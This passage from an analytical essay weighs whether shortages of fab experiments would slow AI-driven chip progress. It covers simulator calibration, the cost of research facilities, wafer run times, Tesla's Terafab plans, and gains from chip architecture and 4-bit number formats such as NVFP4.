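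A neural network can learn to approximate such a simulator. Engineers run the simulator many times, train the network on the inputs and outputs, and use it to predict the results for new inputs. The network produces these predictions almost instantly, but if it is trained only on simulations, it also learns the simulator's mistakes.

Networks trained on measurements avoid that problem but need data that fabs rarely have. *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (2026) describes a real etching process for which the researchers had only 34 experiments to model five properties of a hole. They made up for some of the missing data by asking engineers which settings always push a result in the same direction and building the answers into the model.

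### Faster simulators and faster development

Suppliers report large simulation speed-ups. NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* describes work with the memory maker SK hynix and reports that learned approximations of TCAD cut simulation time from hours to milliseconds. NVIDIA also reports that a quantum-chemistry calculation took five days on 64 ordinary processor cores and about two hours on one of its newest chips. Applied Materials reports that its simulations of surface shapes run up to 35 times as fast, so week-long studies finish the same day.

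These figures may well be accurate, but they measure only computing time. Suppose a learning cycle takes ten weeks, one for simulation and nine for processing and measuring wafers. Making the simulation 35 times as fast shortens the cycle by about 10%. If the simulator were no faster but accurate enough to replace every second wafer run, two cycles would take 11 weeks rather than 20. Accuracy saves much more time than speed here, although speed helps when it lets engineers search many more recipes before they process a wafer.

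The gains look smaller when companies measure something closer to the final result. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, TSMC Integrate AI into Semiconductor Fabs*, NVIDIA's software makes chemistry simulations 50 times as fast on average. For *computational lithography*, the calculations that adjust mask patterns before printing, TSMC has improved cycle time or cost by 20 to 50%. These are different programs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

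NVIDIA makes the much broader claim that TCAD cuts development time from years to months, but it cites no development programme as evidence. Manufacturers have long relied on TCAD simulations, and a new process generation still takes them years.

In a guide to AI in manufacturing, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) gives production results for a system from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. The system reportedly cut the time for optimizing recipes from weeks or months to seconds. That must be the time for the search inside a computer model, because the system then runs the recipe on a real machine and uses the measurements to recalibrate the model. The reported improvements on wafers are more relevant. Results became over 50% more uniform on average, and the number of wafers that fabs had to reprocess because of poor control fell by 30 to 50%. The guide promotes the system,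 so these figures are probably on the favourable side.

### When theory is good enough

Pisano (1994), *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, is a useful guide to when simulation can replace trials. Pisano studied 23 projects in which drug companies developed manufacturing processes. Some companies did a lot of laboratory research before moving to the factory, which Pisano calls *learning before doing*. Companies that did more of this developed their processes faster for conventional chemical drugs, but the extra laboratory work didn't seem to save time for drugs made with biotechnology.

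Pisano's explanation is that chemists understood their reactions well enough to predict what would happen in a factory. Biotechnology was then closer to a craft, and many problems appeared only in the final plant. The study is small and shows only a correlation. It also concerns laboratory experiments rather than computer models, but both save factory trials only if their results hold in the factory.

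Chipmaking includes both kinds of knowledge. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Part of chipmaking | How well theory predicts it | Why engineers still need wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Light passing through the mask and optics | Very well | To check the particular machine |
| Changes in the light-sensitive coating | Fairly well | To fit the model to each coating |
| Thickness of a deposited film | Well, once the rate is known | To measure the rate, which drifts |
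| Shape of a plasma-etched hole | Trends well, exact shapes poorly | To calibrate each recipe |
| Interactions among hundreds of steps | Poorly | To find out which steps interact |
| Rare defects and contamination | Hardly at all | To see enough failures to study |

Theory is strongest in optics, so engineers can do much of the work on masks in software. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language model that writes recipes for correcting mask patterns. For each case, the model gets ten evaluations from commercial software and uses no wafers. An AI workforce could do a lot of this work without waiting for a fab.

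Even in lithography, the physics becomes less certain once the light reaches the wafer. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, a review of AI methods, explains that detailed physical models of the coating are slow, so engineers often use simplified ones. For etching, manufacturers widely use formulas fitted to experimental data that work without a full understanding of the reactions.

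Theory is weakest at predicting interactions that nobody knows to put into a simulator, and failed production ramps have lost the most time to these interactions. Small errors also accumulate. If 25 steps each add an independent 1% error to the same dimension, the combined error is about 5%.

Better theory is probably the most promising way to replace large numbers of wafer experiments with modeling. Faster quantum-chemistry calculations should let researchers compute some reaction rates that they now have to measure, and abundant AI labor could build much more detailed models. But researchers would have to test each new model against silicon before a fab could rely on it.

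### Why simulators need calibration

An etching simulator needs numbers that the machine's control panel doesn't show, such as how many particles of each kind reach the wafer. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these numbers matter when simulating the Bosch process, which alternates between etching silicon and coating the walls of the hole to protect them. Manufacturers use this process to make deep vertical connections through chips.

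With default values, the simulator's predictions of trench depth were off by 82 to 85%. Jia and colleagues then adjusted eight values until the simulator matched about a dozen real trenches for each of two recipes. On eight other trenches per recipe, the average error in depth fell to 2.5% for one recipe and 0.8% for the other. The default values were not meant for these recipes, so an expert's first guess would probably have been closer. Still, a learned approximation of the uncalibrated simulator would have repeated its errors, even though it would have run in milliseconds.

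A dozen trenches is encouragingly few. Finding the right values also took less searching when a language model suggested candidates. After ten rounds, a combined measure of error was 1.86 with random suggestions and 0.77 when the language model supplied half of them. It fell to 0.40 when a fast learned approximation screened further candidates. The extra computation used the same few measurements.

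But each recipe needed its own set of calibrated values, which applied only to new trenches made with that recipe. Those trenches could vary in width and number of etching cycles. Engineers who want to explore a hundred very different recipes may therefore need measurements from many of them, and the simulator is least reliable for the unfamiliar recipes they most want to predict.

Calibrations also go out of date. In Penkov and colleagues' experiment, the recorded carbon rate no longer described the machine. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that a recipe run today would probably not give exactly the same result as it did three years ago, because of hidden variables. She expects some shortage of data to remain even if an AI system has every historical record, since those records rarely cover the small range of settings that matters for a new process. Hatch and Mowery also found that some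 of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the fab where they develop it, and is lost when the company moves the process elsewhere.

### More information from each measurement

A more thorough analysis can sometimes reduce the number of wafers an experiment needs. In the earlier split-lot example, a reliable test of yield took 60 wafers per treatment because of variation between wafers. If sensor records from the machines could explain three quarters of that variation, engineers could subtract the explained part and get the same precision with 15 wafers per treatment.

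Fabs already do some of this. Jia and colleagues cite work by Breidung and colleagues, who used sensor data from polishing machines in a high-volume fab to predict how much material polishing would remove from each wafer. Such predictions give engineers estimates for wafers they don't have time to measure.

AI can also interpret measurements while a machine is still running. *AI and the future of epitaxy* (Bastiman and Lorente, 2026) describes software that reads electron-diffraction images as gallium nitride crystals grow. A calibration that used to take two and a half hours now takes about 30 minutes, and the same procedure worked on the first attempt on another manufacturer's machine. Bastiman and Lorente work for the company that makes the software. They started with a small set of real images and used simulation to generate more, so here too the simulated data depended on real measurements.

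Experimental data probably still contain plenty of unused information. Penkov and colleagues' agent received the thickness of every layer but used only the averages, and did not report that the thickness changed by 1 to 2% from the bottom of the mirror to the top. A more careful analysis of the same data might have revealed a fault in the machine. But in the yield example, if the last quarter of the variation comes from particles that land at random, no analysis of the sensor records can remove it, and engineers still need the 15 wafers.

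## Adding experimental capacity and shortening each run

When better analysis can't get much more out of each wafer, a company can still process more wafers or get results sooner. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.7, a 14-fold increase in experimental capacity would keep effective returns at 1 after a thousandfold increase in cognitive labor. The industry is adding research capacity much more slowly than that.

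### What new research facilities cost

| Facility | Announced cost | Progress | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC Center, California (Applied Materials) | $5 billion | Construction from mid-2024, opened October 2026 | Developing machines and processes together with chip companies |
| NanoIC pilot line, Belgium (imec) | €2.5 billion | Announced May 2024, first cleanroom opened February 2026 | Processes beyond 2 nanometers |
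| Albany NanoTech expansion, New York | $10 billion | Announced December 2023 | Shared research with high-NA EUV |
| Tesla research fab, Texas | About $3 billion | Under construction | Testing new ways to make chips |

Applied Materials' EPIC Center is purely for research. Oreskovic (2026), in *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future*, describes private test areas where competitors such as Micron and SK hynix work with the company's engineers. The building has about 16,000 square metres of cleanroom. Spending will reach $5 billion only as customers' projects get under way (Evertiq, *Applied Materials opens $5 billion EPIC Center in Silicon Valley*, 2026). In 2023, Applied Materials planned to spend up to $4 billion and finish by early 2026.

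Governments pay for more than half of NanoIC. The European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026) lists €700 million from the EU, the same from national and regional governments, and the rest from ASML and other companies. The first extension added 2,000 square metres of cleanroom, bringing imec's total to over 12,000 (Imec, 2026). Asia Electronics Industry's *Imec’s New NanoIC Line to Boost Sub-2nm SoC* dates NanoIC's announcement to May 2024, so the cleanroom area grew by about 20% in 21 months, or 11% a year. At that rate, a 14-fold increase would take 25 years. Floor space is only a rough measure of capacity, though. The pilot line will also add more than 100 tools over five years (Evertiq, 2026), and imec plans another 4,000 square metres of cleanroom (Wiley Industry News, *Imec opens NanoIC pilot line to promote sub-2 nm chip technology*, 2026).

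The four projects add up to about $21 billion. Spread over five years, that is roughly $4 billion a year, or 7% of what the American chip industry alone spent on research in 2024. But it is not far below the $5.0 billion that American chip companies spent on research buildings and equipment in 2022. The second comparison overstates what the projects will spend on buildings and equipment, because some of the announced totals include salaries and running costs.

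### What limits expansion

Building a cleanroom takes a lot of labor. 권 (2026) reports in *어플라이드, 美 반도체 R&D센터 공개…삼성·SK 참여* that the EPIC Center needed more than six million hours of construction work. That is about 3,000 people working for a year.

A fab still needs a lot of work after its building is finished. Manufacturing Dive reported that TSMC had finished building its second fab in Arizona but planned high-volume production only for the second half of 2027. Before then, the company has to install hundreds of machines and qualify each one. Waiting for ASML's most advanced machines can add a year or more, although a customer can sometimes get them ahead of others. Elon Musk says that ASML and other suppliers have brought forward deliveries for Terafab, the chipmaking project of Tesla and SpaceX. Unless the suppliers also build more machines, the earlier deliveries will delay those to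 other customers.

Chip companies are also cautious about expanding. Musk complains that his existing suppliers are comfortable growing only up to a rate much lower than he would like. Their caution is reasonable, because a fab that loses its customers still has to pay for its machines.

The quickest way to get more test wafers is to divert them from production. Bohn and Lapré estimate that experiments make up about 5% of a fab's lots once production is under way. Raising that share to 20% would quadruple the number of experiments and cut output for sale by 16%. If the supply of AI chips would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, a 16% cut would set it back by less than two months.

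This works well for improving a process already in production but badly for a new one, where almost every lot is an experiment from the start. Production lines may also lack the machines a new process needs. By September 2026, only ten high-NA EUV machines were running anywhere, so a company that wanted a hundred for research could not have borrowed them from production.

### More runs or shorter runs

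Suppose a fab has 50 experiments in progress at once and each takes 120 days, so it completes three rounds in a 360-day year. It could double the number of experiments in progress, or halve the time each one takes. Either option would double the number of results per year, and both would need the same number of wafers as each other.

| | Today | Twice as many runs | Runs half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
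| Experiments in progress | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Rounds a year | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Results a year | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Time to answer 300 unrelated questions | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time to find six faults, each hidden by the one before | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Yield gained in a year by building on the best result of each round | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 13.5 points |

Adding experimental capacity and shortening each run are equally good for unrelated questions. Extra parallel runs don't help with the six hidden faults, because nobody can look for the next fault until the previous one is fixed.

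The last row is a more typical case. In each round, engineers try variations on their current best recipe and adopt the best one. The variations' effects on yield average zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and yield is measured without error. The best of 50 variations is about 2.25 points better than the current recipe, and the best of 100 is about 2.51 points better. Doubling the number of attempts therefore adds only 11% to each round's gain, whereas halving the length of each run doubles the number of rounds.

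AI would make short runs even more valuable. If people need 60 days to interpret one 120-day run and plan the next, halving the run shortens the cycle from 180 days to 120, so research goes 1.5 times as fast. If AI does the same work in an hour, halving the run makes research almost exactly twice as fast.

### Spare machines and single wafers

Wafers spend most of a run waiting, so a research line can shorten its runs by having spare machines. In the textbook queue from earlier, keeping machines busy 50% of the time instead of 90% cuts waits by a factor of nine but requires 80% more machines for the same number of wafers. In a real fab, a run might take three times as long as the processing itself, so a 120-day run would include 80 days of waiting. If those waits also shrank by a factor of nine, the run would take about 50 days.

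A company can use extra machines to run more experiments, or it can leave some capacity idle so that each experiment finishes sooner. A production fab can rarely afford to leave expensive machines idle half the time, but on a line built only for research, the faster results could well be worth the expense.

Even when a lot never queues, its wafers wait for one another. If a machine takes two minutes per wafer, a lot of 25 spends 50 minutes there, and each wafer waits for 48 of those minutes while the machine works on the others. Over 1,000 such steps, the lot needs about 35 days, compared with about a day and a half for a wafer travelling alone.

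Rapidus wants to shorten runs by processing every wafer individually. It promises 50 days for a normal 2-nanometer run instead of the typical 120, and 15 days for a priority run. An ordinary hot lot couldn't finish in 15 days because it still has to wait for all 25 of its wafers at every machine. Engineers could also measure each wafer and adjust the settings for the next one, or give every wafer a different recipe.

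The drawback is that single-wafer processing requires more machines. A furnace that heats 100 wafers for four hours averages 2.4 minutes per wafer. If a single-wafer chamber needs ten minutes for the same treatment, the fab needs about four chambers to match the furnace's output. Rapidus does not plan volume production until 2027, so its run times are still targets.

### Writing patterns without masks

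An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on the wafer's coating. This avoids both the cost of masks and the wait for them. The time needed to write one layer is

time = charge per area × area to be written / beam current

At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a beam current of 10 nanoamperes, both plausible for fine patterns, an electron beam takes 83 minutes to write half the area of a one-square-centimetre chip and 41 days to write half the area of a 30-centimetre wafer. Direct writing is therefore practical for a handful of prototype chips, or for a few layers, but not for a normal test lot.

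A machine with a thousand beams could write the wafer in an hour. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing one with even more beams and went bankrupt in 2018.

For a chip designer, direct writing saves a lot of money but little time, since the wafer still has to go through every other step. It is less useful to a process engineer studying how the production process behaves. An electron beam makes different errors from an EUV machine, so a pattern that prints well with one may fail with the other.

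### Putting everything under one roof

Research on a new chip technology usually passes from a materials laboratory to a toolmaker, then to a chip company and finally to a pilot line. Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* compares this to a relay race and attributes years of delay to the handoffs. The EPIC Center is supposed to let the stages overlap. Starting each stage halfway through the previous one would cut the total time for four three-year stages from 12 years to 7.5. The risk is that a surprise in an early stage forces the later ones to start again.

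Applied Materials says the centre could cut the time from concept to commercial use from 10–12 years to as little as six. *應材斥資 50 億美元設矽谷研發中心 攜手台積電加速 AI 晶片創新* (何, 2026) reports a more modest goal of cutting it by at least 30%. Both numbers are forecasts by a company that sells the machines, and it will take years to find out whether either is right.

Sharing a building does less to shorten a single test run. Suppose the fab needs 120 days, the masks 14, and packaging and shipping another 10. Eliminating the time for masks, packaging and shipping would shorten the cycle by 17%. If the fab needed only 15 days, the same saving would shorten it by more than 60%. Companies that want very fast iteration need both a faster fab and a shared building, but they should start with the fab.

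### What Terafab promises and what exists

Musk's plan for Terafab relies heavily on fast iteration. The project starts with Tesla's research fab in Austin, which would make masks, logic chips and memory chips, then package and test the chips, all in one building. *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (Rumage, 2026) quotes Musk's promise of "an incredibly fast recursive loop for improving the chip design". The much larger fab planned elsewhere in Texas is for volume production, and its first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

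NeuronFeed's *Musk Unveils $20B Terafab Chip Factory in Austin* reports the boldest claim, that the research fab could produce new chip versions daily, with a turnaround of less than a week. To finish in a week, a process with 75 mask layers would have to complete one every 2.2 hours, while the best fabs take about 19 hours per layer. A week might be enough for a simple chip, or for changing the last few layers of wafers that are already mostly finished, but it is not believable for a complete advanced processor.

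IT之家's *马斯克要用造火箭的思维造芯片* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Musk was talking about ten test chips a year, which means starting one about every five weeks. If each takes 120 days, engineers will start every chip without knowing how the previous three turned out. To learn from each chip before starting the next, Tesla would have to fit the masks, the run and the testing into 36 days. Musk also admitted that the team doesn't yet know how to make chips, though he expects it to find out.

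The planned size of the research fab makes more sense. *Tesla Q126 Earnings Call Transcript* (Keating, 2026) quotes Musk saying that a few thousand wafers a month are necessary to make sure a production process is sound. At 3,000 wafers a month, the rare defect from the earlier example, which turns up about once in a test lot, would turn up 150 times a month. Writing off $3 billion over five years would add about $17,000 to the cost of each wafer, before materials and staff. Keating doubts that having everything in one building will be such a great advantage.

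So far there is little to measure. Tesla had ordered equipment by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab, targets in-house chip production*). In August, crews were still preparing the ground for the research fab (Tyson, 2026, *Drone flyover reveals rapid progress at Elon Musk’s new ATCF chip fab*). The first working test chip, a block of simple memory circuits of the kind manufacturers commonly use to refine a new process, is targeted for May or June 2027 (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). That would be less than a year after the groundwork, whereas Rapidus, with generous government support, needed 21 months from the start of construction to its first lot of wafers.

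Musk calls his dates "very aggressive". Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* reports that SpaceX has warned investors that Terafab may fail and that its partners, Tesla and Intel, don't have to stay in the project.

### Could robots build capacity fast enough?

Robots could pour concrete, assemble machines and replace worn parts around the clock. They would change less inside a modern fab, where overhead rails already carry wafers from machine to machine. The Samsung engineer who guessed 17 or 18% growth a year was already assuming capable humanoid robots. People who expect robots to automate the whole supply chain, including the factories that make lenses, pumps and lasers, can reasonably expect much faster growth.

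The table shows how long a 14-fold increase in experimental capacity would take at different rates. The last column assumes that fabs first quadruple their experiments by taking wafers from production.

| Growth in capacity | By growth alone | After a fourfold shift from production |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5% a year | 16 years | 8 years |
| Doubling every two years | 7.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |

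The doubling times are assumptions. The first doubling would probably be the slowest, because somebody has to build the robots and the toolmakers' new factories beforehand. To double its output, a toolmaker also needs nearly all of its suppliers to double theirs.

The fourteenfold figure would also keep rising if the number of AI researchers kept growing. At the recent growth rate of the AI chip supply, even experimental capacity that doubled every year would fall further behind. A shortage of experiments therefore seems likely for at least the first few years after AI takes over the thinking, unless companies start expanding their research lines well before then.

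Using robots to build more copies of today's fabs would mainly add parallel runs, which help least when each experiment depends on the result of the last. To make research faster as well as broader, companies would have to use some of the new machines to keep queues short, which would often leave many of those machines idle.

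## Gains from chip architecture and number formats

Adding test wafers is slow, but chips can also improve without them. Designers can arrange the same transistors so that more of them do arithmetic, or simplify the arithmetic so that each calculation needs fewer transistors. They do most of this work on ordinary computers, and it has produced most of the recent gains in AI chips. This is the best evidence against the view that a shortage of test wafers would hold back progress.

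### More arithmetic per instruction

Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. These steps can use far more energy than the calculation. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, describes a general-purpose processor that uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers, although the addition itself needs about 0.03 picojoules.

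GPUs have a simpler design, with an energy overhead of about 30 picojoules per instruction. Nvidia reduced the overhead's share of the total energy by packing more arithmetic into each instruction. The table uses Dally's energy figures, which all assume the same 45-nanometer process, so none of the saving comes from smaller transistors.

| Instruction | Multiplications and additions | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of all energy | Total energy per operation |
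|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers and add a third | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications, added together | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.1 pJ |

The last instruction runs on tensor cores, the matrix units Nvidia introduced in 2017. They suit AI because matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's running time. They also reduce the number of inputs the chip has to fetch. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, which would need 128 inputs if done separately. A matrix unit fetches only the 32 numbers in the two matrices and uses each one four times.

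Chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Developers can often set many of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, to zero with little effect on its answers. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have run up to twice as fast on models whose developers have set at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Dally calculated that Nvidia's best chip became about 1,000 times as fast at running AI models between 2012 and 2023. A year later, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the newer Blackwell chip and calculated a factor of 5,000. The factors in the table multiply together.

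| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2023 | 2012 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| More work per instruction | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | – | 2 |
| *Product* | *1,000* | *4,800* |

On this account, the manufacturing process supplied only 1.3 of the ten doublings up to 2023. Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometer process to a 4-nanometer one by 2024. In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that the spacing of the wires had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three, although the names suggest a factor of seven. He also said that Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two pieces of silicon as one GPU. A second piece doubles the speed but also adds to the cost. Performance rose 5,000-fold but performance per watt rose only 1,250-fold, so the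 newest chip in the comparison uses about four times as much power as the oldest.

Data from Epoch AI confirm the thousandfold total but suggest a different breakdown. Nvidia's K20X chip of 2012 could do 3.9 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, and the H100 of 2022 can do 67 trillion, 17 times as many, without using matrix units or shorter numbers. The H100's matrix units do 8-bit calculations 30 times as fast as its ordinary units do 32-bit ones. Skipping zeros doubles the matrix units' speed, which brings the total gain to about 1,000 times (17 × 30 × 2).

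Dally therefore credits shorter numbers and larger instructions with a factor of 200, but on the H100 the factor is only 30. Extra transistors probably explain much of the difference. A newer process lets designers fit more of them on a chip, but Dally's factor for the process mostly excludes this gain because he bases it on performance per watt. Larger chips and higher power also contributed to the remaining factor of 17, so the process accounts for a factor between 2.5 and 17. Even if it accounts for all 17, shorter numbers, matrix units and skipped zeros still supplied about six of the ten doublings. Epoch AI estimates, across many manufacturers' chips, that matrix units and new number formats account for about half of the improvement since their introduction.

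The trend behind the thousandfold figure is often called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive. The figure also treats an 8-bit calculation as equal to a 32-bit one, although the 8-bit calculation is much less precise. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, argue that mixing precisions in this way nearly doubles the measured rate of progress. They counted only calculations of 16 bits or more, and found that performance per dollar grew by about 41% a year from 2007 to 2025. That rate gives a 61-fold gain over 12 years, far less than 5,000-fold.

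Epoch AI corrects for precision by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, so doubling the speed by halving the bits counts as no progress. On this measure, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Most of the growth came in one spurt, when buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

Forecasts may leave out some of these gains. Davidson's returns parameter for GPUs assumes that computation per dollar grew by 28% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports a similar trend for 32-bit calculations alone, with computation per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, or growing by 32% a year, for GPUs in general. If the parameter leaves out the other gains, it understates what research achieved for AI, but most of the missing gains can't be repeated indefinitely.

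### Why shorter numbers need fewer transistors

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that gives its digits:

value = ±1.fraction × 2^exponent

The *significand* is the fraction together with a leading 1, which the chip doesn't need to store. In long multiplication, the chip combines every bit of one significand with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the significand's length.

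| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Significand length | Pairs of bits to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 24 | 576 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 11 | 121 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 8 | 64 |
| 8-bit (one of two versions) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4-bit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Measured circuits fit this rule well. Going from 32 bits to FP16 reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 4.8, and in Dally's figures the multiplier's area falls from 7,700 to 1,640 square micrometres, a factor of 4.7.

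The rule covers only the multiplier. A matrix unit also adds up the products, using longer numbers so that small terms don't disappear. As multipliers shrink, the adders and wiring take up a growing share of the chip. By Dally's factors, going from 32 bits to 8 gave a 16-fold gain, but going from 8 to 4 only doubled the speed.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip runs 4-bit calculations three times as fast as 8-bit floating-point ones, but part of the gain for AI came from making the chip worse at other calculations. According to Epoch AI's data, its peak speed for 8-bit integers is less than 4% of the earlier Blackwell's. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia has also cut back on 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need.

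### Fitting a model into four bits

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Nvidia's NVFP4 makes such a small set of numbers usable by giving each block of 16 values a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per value. If the largest value in a block is 0.12, the chip can use a scale of 0.02, so 0.12 becomes 6. A value of 0.044 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.04.

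A single unusually large value spoils this. If the block also contained 1.2, the scale would have to be 0.2, and 0.044 would round to zero. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from Nvidia, describes a remedy. Before rounding, the software adds and subtracts the values in a group according to a fixed pattern, which spreads the large value across all of them. It does the same to the other matrix, and the two changes cancel out when the chip multiplies the matrices.

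Rounding errors can also build up during training. If 2.2 always rounds to 2, thousands of small corrections to the model will all be slightly too small. Nvidia's method therefore rounds some values up or down at random. 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 the rest of the time, so the average is still 2.2.

### Testing a format in software

Researchers can test 4-bit formats on chips that have no 4-bit circuits. They round each number to the nearest value the new format allows, convert it back to 16 bits, and do the calculation as usual. The run is no faster than normal, but it shows how well a model trains with the coarser numbers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that Nvidia's early work on NVFP4 used this method. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025) evaluated thousands of combinations of rounding and scaling methods, far more than anyone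 could build as chips.

Short tests can mislead, though. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* and found that the weaker ones often looked better at first. The ranking didn't settle until well after 150 billion *tokens*, the pieces of words that a language model reads. One model with 8 billion weights, using 4 bits in every layer, trained normally for 300 billion tokens before it failed.

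Even a test of that length is quick compared with a wafer run in a fab. Training normally takes about six operations per weight per token, so the test needs 1.4 × 10^22 operations. A thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would finish it in about ten hours, and could do nearly 300 such tests in the 120 days that one full wafer run takes. Better chips also reduce the cost of running the next test.

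Some gains don't need a new chip. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used chips without 4-bit circuits. They reduced memory use and communication by storing and sending intermediate results in 4 bits and calculating in 8 bits.

A company has to build new circuits to get faster arithmetic, but it may not need much silicon to test the idea. Dally describes a test chip of 0.153 square millimetres, on which Nvidia found that giving small groups of numbers their own scale factors added 0.8% to the energy used. In his 2026 talk, Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $900 million, compared with about $21 million for two sets of masks and two first lots of wafers at 7 nanometres. Labour would then account for about 98% of the combined cost, though masks for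 the newest processes are more expensive.

### What four-bit training costs

Researchers compare number formats by a model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest of these runs, on a model with 550 billion weights.

| Source | Training run | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 8-bit | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
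| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | Two models of different sizes | 16-bit | Under 1% for the smaller, under 0.6% for the larger |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion weights, 20 trillion tokens | 16-bit | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 and 30 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 16-bit | Under 1.2% and under 0.81% |

The gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training seems to shrink as models grow, but the figure for the largest model is the least certain because Nvidia never trained a full 16-bit version of it. Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points during training and compared them with the 4-bit model over the next 74 billion tokens. This could understate the damage from training on trillions of earlier tokens in 4 bits.

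Training in 4 bits has a small effect on test scores. The 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. On coding, it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap the researchers suspect is partly noise. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros among the gradients, the values that determine how each weight changes. The number of zeros returned to normal when the researchers switched the model back to 16 bits.

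All of these runs kept about 15% of the network, mostly the final layers, in higher precision than 4 bits. If that part accounts for 15% of the computation and stays in 16 bits either way, moving the rest from 8 bits to 4 makes training about 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast. The higher loss offsets some of this gain. If each doubling of training computation lowers the loss by 3%, closing a gap of 1.5% takes 41% more computation, which leaves a net gain of 12%. With a gap of 0.4%, the net gain is 45%. These figures are rough, and developers can narrow the gap by finishing the training in 16 bits.

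Shorter numbers are easier to use once a model has been trained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adapting most of the model's weights to 4 bits after the main training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model on many tests. One model solved 52.2% of the problems on a software-repair test in both versions. In the 4-bit version, its score fell from 24.4% to 22.1% on a test of command-line work and rose from 17.2% to 19.1% on a test of office tasks.

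### How much is left

Shorter numbers have given the largest gain, but they can't get much shorter. Nvidia has halved their length three times since 2012, from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings remain before a number is a single bit. If each doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, but the practical gain would be smaller because a model with coarser weights behaves like a smaller model. *Quartet* (2025) finds that training in 4 bits can still be the best choice for many models, since the savings outweigh the lost capacity. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea of effective capacity to study even shorter weights. If 2-bit weights made a chip twice as fast but made the model act as if it had half as many weights, developers would gain very little. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) offers a theoretical argument that low precision can make error fall more slowly as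 computation grows, but need not stop it from falling.

Designers could also use the remaining bits better by storing numbers in a logarithmic format, which keeps only their exponents. Dally gives a worst-case rounding error of 9% for a 4-bit version, compared with 13% for floating-point numbers of the same length. With this format, a chip can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents, but adding the numbers themselves becomes harder.

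Larger instructions can improve efficiency only a little more. Dally says that overhead is now about 11%, so removing all of it would make a chip at most 1.12 times as efficient. Skipping three of every four multiplications instead of two would double the speed again, if developers can find models that tolerate so many zeros. These three generous estimates multiply to about nine (4 × 1.12 × 2). In 2024, Dally forecast a similar gain in efficiency, about tenfold, from better number formats, more skipped zeros and less movement of data.

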